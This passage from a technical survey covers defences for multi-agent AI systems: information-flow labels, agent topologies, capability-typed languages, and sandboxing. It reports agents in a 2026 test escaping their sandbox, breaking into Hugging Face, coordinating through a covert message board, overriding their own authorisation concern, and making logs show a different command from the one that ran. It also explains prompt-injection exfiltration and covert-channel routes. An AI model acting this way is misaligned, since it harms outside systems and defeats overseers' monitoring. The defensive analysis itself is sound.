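The simplest restriction on the notification agent is a closed list of recipients. If the agent could email only company addresses, it could not send the numbers to an outside account. But one of the attackers Naik and colleagues consider is a junior employee, whose address would be on the list. The list would also prevent the agent from emailing customers, and it would not stop an attack that copies data into the public table.

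Such lists are also fragile. In one test in *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), limiting each agent's permitted destinations blocked all 45 attacks, but adding one unnecessary outside destination let 30 of them succeed. In another test, a fixed list failed to stop three attacks that sent data to a public code-review comment, a permitted destination that outsiders could see.

A tighter rule would set the recipients from the user's request before any agent reads the database. None of the five questions in the experiment asked for an email, so under this rule the notification agent would have been unavailable and every email attack would have failed. The user could no longer say "email whoever manages the smallest department", because the system must read the database to identify that person. In such cases, the software could ask the user to confirm the address.

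Separate sessions would address the other half of the attack. The five questions were all about departments, which are in the public table, but Naik and colleagues' system gave the database agent access to the private table whenever the user had it. If privileged users had to open a separate session to use that access, the planted entry could not have exposed private data during these questions.

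That leaves questions that need both tables. Suppose the private table also contained salaries, and a manager wanted the average for each department. The agent would have to read the department names, including the planted one, in a session that can also read private data. The designer could remove the notification agent and all write access from that session, but the manager would then have to send any results by hand. I think this restriction is reasonable for a database of Social Security numbers, but it would irritate a team that analyses private records and emails the results every day.

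### Labels that survive both messages

Information-flow control could allow the combined session and still stop the leak if labels pass from agent to agent. The data goes from the database agent to the orchestrator, and then to the notification agent, before it reaches the email tool. Both messages are ordinary text, which doesn't carry a label unless the software attaches one.

Suppose that only the human resources (HR) staff may read the private table, and that the designer labels the public table untrusted because outsiders can add to it. If the software attaches each agent's context label to every message it sends, the labels develop as follows:

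| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted entry in the public table | Untrusted | All employees |
| Social Security numbers | Trusted | HR staff |
| Database agent's reply | Untrusted | HR staff |
| Orchestrator's instruction | Untrusted | HR staff |
| Notification agent's email | Untrusted | HR staff |

When the notification agent tries to send the email, the permitted-flow policy blocks it because the attacker isn't on the HR staff. The policy would also block an email to a junior employee, which the closed list of company addresses would allow. If the designer treats a write to the public table as a message to all employees, the policy also stops the copying attack. GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase would not change the label.

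The protection fails if either hop drops the label. If the orchestrator receives the database agent's reply as an unlabelled tool result, and the software treats unlabelled results as public, as Microsoft's framework does, the email passes the confidentiality check even if every agent enforces its own labels perfectly. The agents also cannot be relied on to declare the labels, since a hijacked database agent could describe the numbers as public. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' design, the software that connects to each data source assigns the labels, and agents cannot remove them.

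The drawback is label creep across the whole system. Once the database agent has read the private table, its replies carry the HR label, and so does everything the orchestrator writes afterwards. The orchestrator could no longer email anyone outside HR without approval, even to arrange a meeting. Restarting the database agent for each question would clear its context, but the earlier private reply would remain in the orchestrator's history. An average salary would also carry the HR label, even if the company were happy to publish it, so someone in HR would have to declassify the figure before the notification agent could send it.

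## How labels spread in different arrangements of agents

Label creep is hard to reverse because combining labels can only make them stricter. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proved that if an agent's label forbids a message, reading more data can never unblock it. With three possible readers and two levels of trust, a label can get stricter at most four times, by losing each reader and its trusted status, after which the agent is not allowed to send anything to anyone.

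Splitting work between agents can limit label creep, because each agent has its own context. One agent can read private data while another stays free to act. How well this works depends on the topology, meaning which agents can message which others. An orchestrator that passes on every message, like the one OMNI-LEAK attacked, would pick up the label of everything it handled.

### A model of agents, links and tasks

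*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) simulates how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce label creep. The simulation doesn't run a language model. Each agent is a node in a network, and linked agents can send messages to each other. A task is a set of tool calls, each assigned to one agent, and some calls need the results of earlier ones.

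When a call needs a result from another agent, the result travels by the shortest route through the network. Each agent's label is either high or low sensitivity. An agent's label becomes high if it makes a sensitive call or receives anything from an agent whose label is high, even if it only passes the message on. Agents remember what they have handled, and the model has no declassification, so a high label stays high until the task ends.

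Gregory and colleagues define loss as the share of tool calls that either bring in sensitive data or run under a high label. They compare each arrangement with an ideal network for the same task, in which two agents have a direct link if one needs the other's result and no link otherwise. The difference between the two losses is the excess loss, the part caused by the arrangement rather than the task.

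Suppose agent A makes a sensitive call and passes the result to B, which uses it in a call of its own. Agent C then makes a harmless call and passes the result to D. The labels depend on whether the agents have direct links or communicate through a shared hub:

| Call made by | Direct links | Shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| A | High | High |
| B | High | High |
| C | Low | Low |
| D | Low | High |
| Loss | 2 of 4, or 50% | 3 of 4, or 75% |

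D did not depend on A, but C's harmless result reached D through a hub that still held A's result. The excess loss is therefore 25 percentage points.

The order of the calls also affects the labels. If the hub had delivered C's result before A's, D's call would have stayed low. The four calls have six valid orders, and D's call is high in three of them, so the average excess is 12.5 points if all six are equally likely. A designer could reduce label creep without any trade-off by scheduling the harmless parts of a task first.

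A real orchestrator could lose more calls than the simulated one. In the simulation, the instruction to start work carries no label. But a language model that reads A's result before writing C's instructions could include something from that result in them. Under FIDES's rules, C's call would then also be labelled high, and all four calls would count as lost.

### How much the arrangement matters

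The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, with up to 10,000 combinations of call order and message order per task. Gregory and colleagues compared four standard arrangements of five agents, along with several random networks. The star adds an orchestrator as its hub, and the hierarchy adds a supervisor and two managers. These extra agents only pass messages on. The table gives the excess loss when four of the 20 calls are sensitive, and the number of links that each arrangement needs:

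| Arrangement | Excess loss | Links, 5 working agents | Links, 20 working agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (every pair linked) | None | 10 | 190 |
| Ring | About 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points | 7 | 22 |
| Star | About 5 points | 5 | 20 |

In a 20-call task, five percentage points is one call, so the arrangement has a modest effect. The four sensitive calls already account for 20 points of loss in every arrangement, and the calls that depend on their results add more. The excess grew as tasks got longer, however, because more results had to pass through intermediaries.

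Across nine arrangements, networks with a larger share of their possible links almost always had lower loss (rank correlation −0.96). But someone has to monitor those links, and in a mesh their number grows with the square of the number of agents.

Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can come close to the mesh, and say that one such design needs 70% fewer links on average. But the network they drew from that design for the five-agent test happened to have seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than the mesh, so the test doesn't show that a sparse network does well.

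Adding agents reduced the total loss because it spread the same calls over more contexts. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the total loss in every arrangement. In the OMNI-LEAK system, for instance, separate database agents could handle the private and public tables. Grouping increased the excess loss only because it reduced the ideal network's loss even more. A star benefits less from grouping, since its hub still collects every label.

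These figures show how labels spread under the model's rules. They don't show how often real work would stop, because the measure counts every call under a high label as lost, including calls that a policy would allow, such as an HR agent updating an HR record. Still, even the ideal network had substantial losses, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace declassification.

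### More links can also leak more

Experiments with real language models seem to support the opposite advice. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) put personal details in one agent's memory and told another agent, the attacker, to seek information from the others over ten rounds. With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details in a fully connected network and 13.0% in a chain. Within the chain, the rate fell from 21.8% when the two agents were neighbours to 1.3% when they were at opposite ends. The paper therefore recommends sparse or hierarchical networks. The pattern was less clear with GPT-4o, which leaked only about 1–5% in any arrangement.

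The two results are compatible because the experiments treat links differently. In Liu and colleagues' test, every agent reads all its neighbours' output and no software checks labels, so each link exposes the data to another reader. In the simulation, a result is sent only when a task needs it, and a direct link lets it reach its destination without passing through other agents. Dense links are therefore a good choice only if software enforces the labels on every link.

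In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested 485 scenarios without labels. Even with no attacker, private data reached an added agent in 35% of scenarios in a star, 44–46% in peer-to-peer networks and 50% in a hierarchy. The hierarchy did worse than the star here but slightly better in the simulation. Changing only the software framework changed the amount of leakage about 150-fold, so a diagram of the links between agents is a poor guide to how much a system will leak.

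### Keeping agents' contexts separate

This variation arises partly because frameworks differ in what they give a new sub-agent. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a star arrangement in which each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the text that the orchestrator writes for it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) reports that a sub-agent in OpenClaw can receive its parent's full chat history and tool settings. A sub-agent that inherits this history also receives any planted instructions the parent has read. Starting a new agent therefore provides isolation only if the software limits what the agent inherits.

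The hub's context also needs protection. In the simulation, the hub's label rises because it handles every message. But software can forward a result without letting the hub's model read it, as FIDES does with variables. In the example, the hub would then pass A's result to B unread, and the label on D's call would stay low.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that a hub can let an attack through when it mixes data into its instructions. They protected three agents separately with CaMeL, a design in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted data. The orchestrator, acting as the hub, inserted a summary of database records into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent trusted the whole request, so it followed an instruction planted in the records and emailed the data to an outside address.

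Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected individually, and never with separate channels. Separating the channels made some tasks harder to complete, though only modestly for the strongest models.

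### APPA's disposable branches

When an agent has to act on the contents of data, it cannot simply forward the data unread. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, lets the agent start a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, to read the data and report back.

In their example, a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. If it read the tracker directly, its context would become untrusted and it could no longer write to the database. With APPA, it proceeds as follows:

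1. Before anyone reads the page, the agent fixes the format of the answer: a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component from a fixed list.
2. APPA starts a child with a copy of the agent's transcript and its current label.
3. The child reads the page, and only the child's label becomes untrusted.
4. Ordinary code checks that the child's answer fits the format, passes on the three values and discards the child's transcript.

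A child agent has to inherit its parent's label as well as its transcript. Otherwise, an agent that had read private data could create a child with a clean label to send that data out. The child can return free text, but the text keeps the child's label, and the label on the parent's context becomes stricter if the parent accepts the text. If the parent abandons the child, the parent's label doesn't change. However, any email the child has already sent can't be unsent, so the child's tools still need limits.

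Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios of their own and on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs with three current models. These runs repeated the same 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

On the office scenarios, APPA completed 88–90% of the tasks, compared with 90–92.5% for the same system with permissive policies. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed child branches, completion with one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 88% to 56.5%, but no attack succeeded. The branches therefore let APPA complete tasks that the labels would otherwise have blocked, while the checks provided the security. But Kravchenko and colleagues designed these scenarios to exercise APPA's features. On the public benchmark, APPA completed only 64–77% of tasks, while unprotected agents completed 83–98%.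 Part of that gap comes from three tasks whose automatic grader required an exact phrase that APPA's restricted answers often lacked.

APPA also did much better than two versions of FIDES on the office scenarios, but this is weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the policies that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for FIDES left out several of the rules the scenarios tested, such as exactly who may receive each document.

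### What a restricted answer can still carry

An answer in a fixed format can still be false, as with FIDES's constrained answers. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat it as untrusted unless the designer decides that answers in that format count as trusted.

The format also limits how much information can get through. If it allows 10,000 ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, the child can choose among 10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 answers, so each answer can carry up to log₂ 320,000, or about 18.3 bits. If the child has read private data and the designer lets its answer count as public, two answers can reveal a six-digit login code, which needs about 20 bits. If the parent already knows the ticket number, it can leave that field out, which reduces the capacity to 5 bits.

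A long list of small numbers can spell out a sentence, so *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) limits the length of lists as well as ruling out free text.

*L3M* (2026) presents a stricter design, in which the reading agent gets none of its parent's files, has no network access, and can return only one of three answers. Each call then gives the page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the parent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. The reader also has no private data to leak, whereas APPA's child has its parent's whole transcript and relies on labels to keep it from sending any of that out. However, L3M's reader can't use the earlier conversation to interpret the page.

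The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for external release. The answer is a single bit, but a false "yes" releases the whole draft. The software therefore has to check the source's authority to approve the release as well as the format of its answer. In APPA's support example, a manager has to approve a later refund, and the approval covers only that exact payment.

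### SafeFlow's labels on a workflow

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of agents dividing a harmful task into steps that each look acceptable. It builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls in a workflow and copies labels along the graph's edges. Its seven labels describe kinds of risk rather than permitted readers. Two mark sensitive data and credentials, four mark risky actions such as sending data outside or running code, and one marks untrusted text that tries to control the planning.

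In SafeFlow's example, a user asks the system to read an SSH configuration file, extract a token and email it. One agent reads the file, a second rewrites the token and a third prepares the email. SafeFlow holds the email while it checks the whole graph, then blocks the email because it finds a path from a credential to an outside recipient. The example doesn't show the need for a graph very well, since the user's request names all three steps and a check of the request alone could have caught the leak.

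In experiments on 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The best of three rival defences, which looked only at the prompt and the next action, reduced it to 27.5%. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, SafeFlow's rate rose to 22.8%, so carrying the labels across agents accounts for much of the benefit. SafeFlow completed 89–92% of harmless tasks, only about 4 to 5 percentage points less than the unprotected system. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

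Even so, about one attack in eight succeeded, and attacks designed to hide the evidence from SafeFlow succeeded 21–25% of the time. Ordinary code applies the final rules, but a language model supplies some of the labels and summarises what happened at each step. If the model misses a credential, the code won't apply the rules for credentials to it. A designer could avoid some of these errors by labelling known sources in advance, such as by marking everything in the SSH folder as a credential.

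SafeFlow also depends on a complete record of the workflow. If the log omits the message between the agent that read the file and the agent that prepared the email, the graph contains two unconnected events and the email may go out. Dai and colleagues recommend holding back any risky action whose origin is unclear. That would stop this email, but a system with incomplete logs would then block harmless emails too.

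## The 2026 test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents attacked other companies' systems as a way to pass the test, and no outsider had planted instructions for them to find.

Each task in the test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what they could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model trained to be persistent was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

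### A package server with two unintended uses

Each agent worked in its own container, where it could run commands but could not connect directly to the internet. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package server inside its network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. Agents in separate tests used the same server, and until July many of them shared one credential for it.

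Agents could therefore leave things on the server for others to find, and the server could reach the internet on their behalf. They had discovered both uses by the end of May, during training:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | One team noticed, but the tests continued |
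| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert the next day and let the test run on |
| 4 July | Overloaded the server | Rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing yet |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

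On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It still could not connect to the internet, because OpenAI enforced its network rules separately. The agent got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the service those rules allowed it to use. EchoLeak also used a permitted service, Teams, but Teams forwarded requests by design, whereas Artifactory did so because of flaws its developer did not know about.

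OpenAI also gave some agents a web cache for reading internet content, but the cache accepted requests that made changes. In May, agents in an unrelated training run found other people's Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create a repository through the cache.

### What the agents reached, and why they wanted it

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Using these credentials and some unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

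Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. On Hugging Face's side, the attack began when its servers ran code hidden in a dataset uploaded by an outsider. A tighter sandbox around dataset processing could have limited the damage even after OpenAI's sandbox had failed.

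METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to generate the secret strings, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw they had used, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

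Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The lack of malice made little difference to what the agents accessed, but it does affect which defences could help. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing when the first agents began probing the server.

Difficult tasks made the behaviour more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more when a tool or internet access was missing. Restricting an agent's capabilities therefore has a drawback besides the work it blocks, because a persistent agent may look for a way around the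 restriction.

The incident is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would compromise real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The incident is better evidence of what a sandbox has to withstand when those protections are missing or fail.

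### A sandbox that someone forgot to close

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases, disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

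These models did not need a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment. A working block on outside connections would have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the models believed. The software could test the block by trying to contact an outside server before each test and refusing to start if it connects. This check takes almost no effort, but it finds only the routes that someone thought to try.

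Integrity labels would not have corrected the false statement about the simulation. It came from the people running the test, so the labels would have marked it as trusted.

### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Two months after the attack, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and his account of the incident contains evidence for both answers.

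Some of what happened points to careless operation, which OpenAI could correct. Green criticises the company for doing nothing when a team saw the message board in May, and for rebuilding the server in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But the patch would not have protected Hugging Face, because agents used that flaw against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack was over.

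Other evidence suggests that a serious risk would remain even with competent operation. Green notes that the package server was the agents' only permitted route to the network, and that they got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. He also points to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. In September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its defences, it paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet names. This gap was already known, because the `ping` leak in Claude Code had used the same kind of lookup.

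In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine. The firm concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for an agent this skilled, because each extra feature, even a display, gives the agent more software to attack. The finding applies to standard virtual machines, and one with fewer features should be harder to escape.

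OpenAI now requires virtual machines for risky test code and adds two separate layers of network control, so an agent that escapes its machine still has to get past the network controls. It has also removed Artifactory from the test environment and barred high-risk agents from reaching the internet, even through another service. These agents can use only cached content, so they can't install a package or read a page that hasn't been stored for them. OpenAI paused some of its training while it did this work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

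These layers help only if they fail independently. In July, the container and the network rules both let the agents reach the same package server, although they looked like separate protections.

OpenAI also relies more on monitoring. It says that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A warning also may not be enough. After the alert of 27 June, staff traced the activity to the right test and still let it continue.

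### Labels when the planner is the problem

FIDES assumes that the planner's model is trustworthy and that only its data may be hostile. Suppose a designer had nevertheless put an ExploitGym agent under FIDES's two policies, and that each action below was a separate tool call:

| Action | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the package server to fetch an outside page, before reading any outside text | Allows it | Allows it |
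| Log in with a credential found on a public page | Blocks it, because the page is untrusted | Allows it, because the page is public |
| Do what another agent's message asks | Blocks it, if the message has an untrusted label | Allows it, unless private data is involved |
| Copy Hugging Face's private data to a public dataset | Blocks it, if the data has an untrusted label | Blocks it only if the data has a private label |

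The first action passes both policies because the agent had read only its task when it chose the action, and the request contains no secret. Labels could have stopped some of the later steps. But stopping the last one would have required a label for Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI's software had no way to get one from a company whose systems the agents were not supposed to reach.

The agents also worked through a shell rather than making a separate tool call for each action, and one shell command can start a program that performs many actions. If the trusted-action policy treated all shell output as untrusted and every command as consequential, it would block the agent's second command. Exempting the shell would leave nearly everything the agent did unchecked.

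The agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept collecting new commands and running them there. A policy in OpenAI's software could have checked the agents' requests to post those commands, but no check at OpenAI could have covered what the commands then did.

A check also has to examine the command that will actually run. METR found that some agents had learned to make their records show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts contained clear signs of this, and all of these cases were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. If an agent can interfere with the software that runs its commands, a label check may approve a harmless command while a different one runs. Information-flow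 control therefore needs a sandbox strong enough to protect the checking software from the agent.

### Links that nobody drew

OpenAI had intended the test agents to work alone, so a diagram of the system would have shown no links between them, but the package server connected them. METR reports that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that posting there required only the permissions needed to install packages. The agents wrote their messages as folder names.

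Sandboxing each agent does not close such a channel if every sandbox allows access to the same server. Label tracking that followed only official messages would also miss it. Gregory and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that agents need stronger controls, but in their simulation labels spread only when one task step uses another's result or when agents pass that result along. The test agents had separate tasks and exchanged no official messages, so a hidden note would not have changed any label in that model. The server could carry the labels only by attaching them to everything an agent could leave behind, including folder names.

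Removing agents' permission to write might not stop them from communicating. METR found that agents first noticed one another through traces of package downloads on the shared server, and only later began writing messages. Suppose agents can see whether anyone has fetched each of 20 obscure packages from such a server. One agent can fetch some and leave others, creating any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns for another to read. Lampson's read-only program leaked data in much the same way. Giving each test its own package server would close the channel but would require storing and maintaining many copies.

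The messages changed what agents did. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it recognised that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

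Green sees the two parts of a computer worm in this: text that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the text on. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening with email, Slack and shared documents in place of the package server, and people's personal agents in place of the test agents. He also cites OpenAI research showing that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though he knew of none spreading in the wild.

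A company can give each test agent its own package server, but personal agents need shared email because people use it to reach one another. The software could instead label every incoming message untrusted, including those from other agents, and require the user's approval before a consequential action. That would have stopped "GO" from counting as permission. It would also stop a personal agent from accepting a colleague's new meeting time without asking its user, if the designer counts calendar changes as consequential.

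## Capabilities and labels combined in one system

Label checks on separate tool calls don't suit agents that work through a shell, as OpenAI's test agents did. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead has the agent write its program in a language whose compiler limits what the program can do. The compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, and the language can express both permissions and labels.

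### A program that must pass a check

Their system, ELBA, uses Haskell. In Haskell, a program's type describes the result it produces and also the effects it may have, such as reading a file or using the network. The developer calls the model through a function named `agent`, and the surrounding code determines what type of program the model must return. ELBA then works in three steps:

1. It sends the model the request, the functions the program may use and the required type.
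2. It checks the type of the program the model writes. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. It runs the program.

Suppose a developer builds a public calculator whose answer must be a whole number, and a visitor asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write a Haskell program that does both. But any Haskell program that deletes files has the type `IO`, for input and output, instead of the required whole-number type, so the compiler rejects it. Standard Haskell has a few functions that get around this rule, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell leaves them out.

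### A folder permission and a trusted bibliography

Most agents need some effects, so the developer defines narrower types that allow only those. For files, Zhou and colleagues define a type of program that can read and write only through a value called a `Path`. This is an object capability, a value that is itself the permission to use something. The agent can't create a `Path` from text, so a program that tries to read `/etc/passwd` by name fails the type check. The agent can only narrow a `Path` it already has, for example from a folder to one file inside it. The compiler can't tell where a file name will lead, so the library checks this while the program runs and refuses anything outside the original folder.

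An operating-system sandbox also restricts access to folders, but it usually applies the same limits to a whole process, whereas a program can give a `Path` to one function and withhold it from another. Zhou and colleagues consider the two methods complementary.

In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer gives it functions to search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. The fetching function returns a `Trusted Bib`. The appending function accepts only that type, and the agent can't create one any other way. The agent can sort and filter entries with ordinary code, but it can't add one it has invented. The appending function is a capability to write to the file, and the `Trusted` wrapper works as an integrity label. The wrapper guarantees only where an entry came from, so a planted instruction could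 still make the agent cite an irrelevant paper from DBLP.

In a test of 100 bibliographies, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The ordinary agent wrote its entries from search results and memory, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of the types from that of using DBLP. A single tool that fetched and appended an entry would also have prevented invented citations, but the model would have had to inspect entries one by one to find, say, the earliest paper.

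### Labels that change as the program runs

For general information-flow control, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label for the running program, much like FIDES's context label. If the program downloads a page from an unknown site, the label records that the site may have influenced the program. LIO then stops the program if it tries to write somewhere that requires more trustworthy data. LIO makes this check at run time, while the compiler ensures that the program can't act without going through LIO.

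LIO can also run part of a program separately and return the result in a closed wrapper, which leaves the label on the rest of the program unchanged. FIDES's quarantined model and APPA's child branches work similarly. A sub-agent in ELBA can keep its tools, unlike the quarantined model, because LIO checks each call against the sub-agent's own label. For example, the sub-agent can read untrusted text and draft a message. The outer agent then passes the unopened draft to a sending function, which checks the draft's label and the recipient.

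### Why a sub-agent can't escape its parent's policy

A program written by the model can call `agent` again, for instance to look at a search result before deciding what to do next. In the bibliography example, this call is inside a program that may only use the three DBLP functions, so the compiler requires the sub-agent's program to have the same type, which in effect enforces Lampson's rule about helpers. If the parent asked for a program with unrestricted file access, its own program would fail the check. The parent can ask for something stricter, such as plain text with no effects. It can also ask for a program that takes a `Path`, and then supply the `Path` for a single subfolder.

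Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that if the language guarantees a property *P* for the tool calls of every program of a given type, *P* still holds when those programs contain agent calls. Let *aₙ* be an ordinary function that asks the model for a program, checks it and runs it, with at most *n* levels of agents in total. The function *a₀* returns nothing. When *aₙ₊₁* runs a program, any agent calls in that program use only functions of level *n* or below. By induction, every level is an ordinary program that has passed the check, so *P* applies to it.

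The proof holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker fully controls the model, but it assumes that the compiler and the developer's library are correct. *P* concerns only tool calls, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from how long a program takes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading any data, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed when there was no attack:

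| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Many Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads, and ELBA can read a message and then write another program in response. However, its policies reduced the number of tasks it completed across the four models from 64 to 37.

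All four models resisted every ordinary AgentDojo attack without the policies, so those attacks gave no evidence about whether the policies work. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, they removed its real task and left only the attacker's instructions. These attacks succeeded 16% to 42% of the time without policies, depending on the model, and never succeeded in 2,940 runs with them. The agents completed 40–48% of their tasks with policies, compared with 67–76% without policies. The attack results are strong evidence that the software enforces its policies, but they cover only five attack goals in one simulated workplace.

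The figure of zero excludes 29 runs that AgentDojo's grader counted as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs and found no violation. Their policy, like the public-only rule for web fetching, allows such a request only before the agent has read sensitive data, so it would also stop the leak through 32 permitted pages.

### What the typed language costs

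Failed type checks led to an average of only 0.13 retries per run, and ELBA gave up in 7 of 2,688 runs. It took about three times as long as CaMeL overall, mainly because it requests new programs from the model as it reads data. ELBA doesn't retry after a label violation. A violation can stop a program after some of its actions have already happened, leaving the task half finished.

The larger burden falls on the developer. The guarantee covers the whole application only if all of it is written in Haskell, including the code around the agent. The developer also has to write the library's types correctly. If the bibliography library accidentally let the agent create a `Trusted Bib`, a program with invented citations would pass the check.

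*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that doesn't require rewriting the application. TACIT checks only the code that the agent submits, so the agent itself can be written in any language. It uses an experimental Scala feature that records which capabilities each function can use. The agent receives secret files in a `Classified` wrapper and can process their contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't send anything out. A separate, trusted model can summarise a secret file. The user sees the summary, but the agent's own model receives only asterisks.

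With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, mostly because a user asked for them directly. Writing typed code had little effect on ordinary tasks. Agents using TACIT did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than agents with ordinary tool calls on customer-service tasks, and slightly worse on a coding benchmark (41.7% against 43.3%). This suggests that ELBA's losses come from its policies rather than the typed language.

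The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of code, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. If the agent starts an outside program such as Git, the type system cannot control what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. They have not evaluated TACIT with several agents.

### One permission from user to sub-agent

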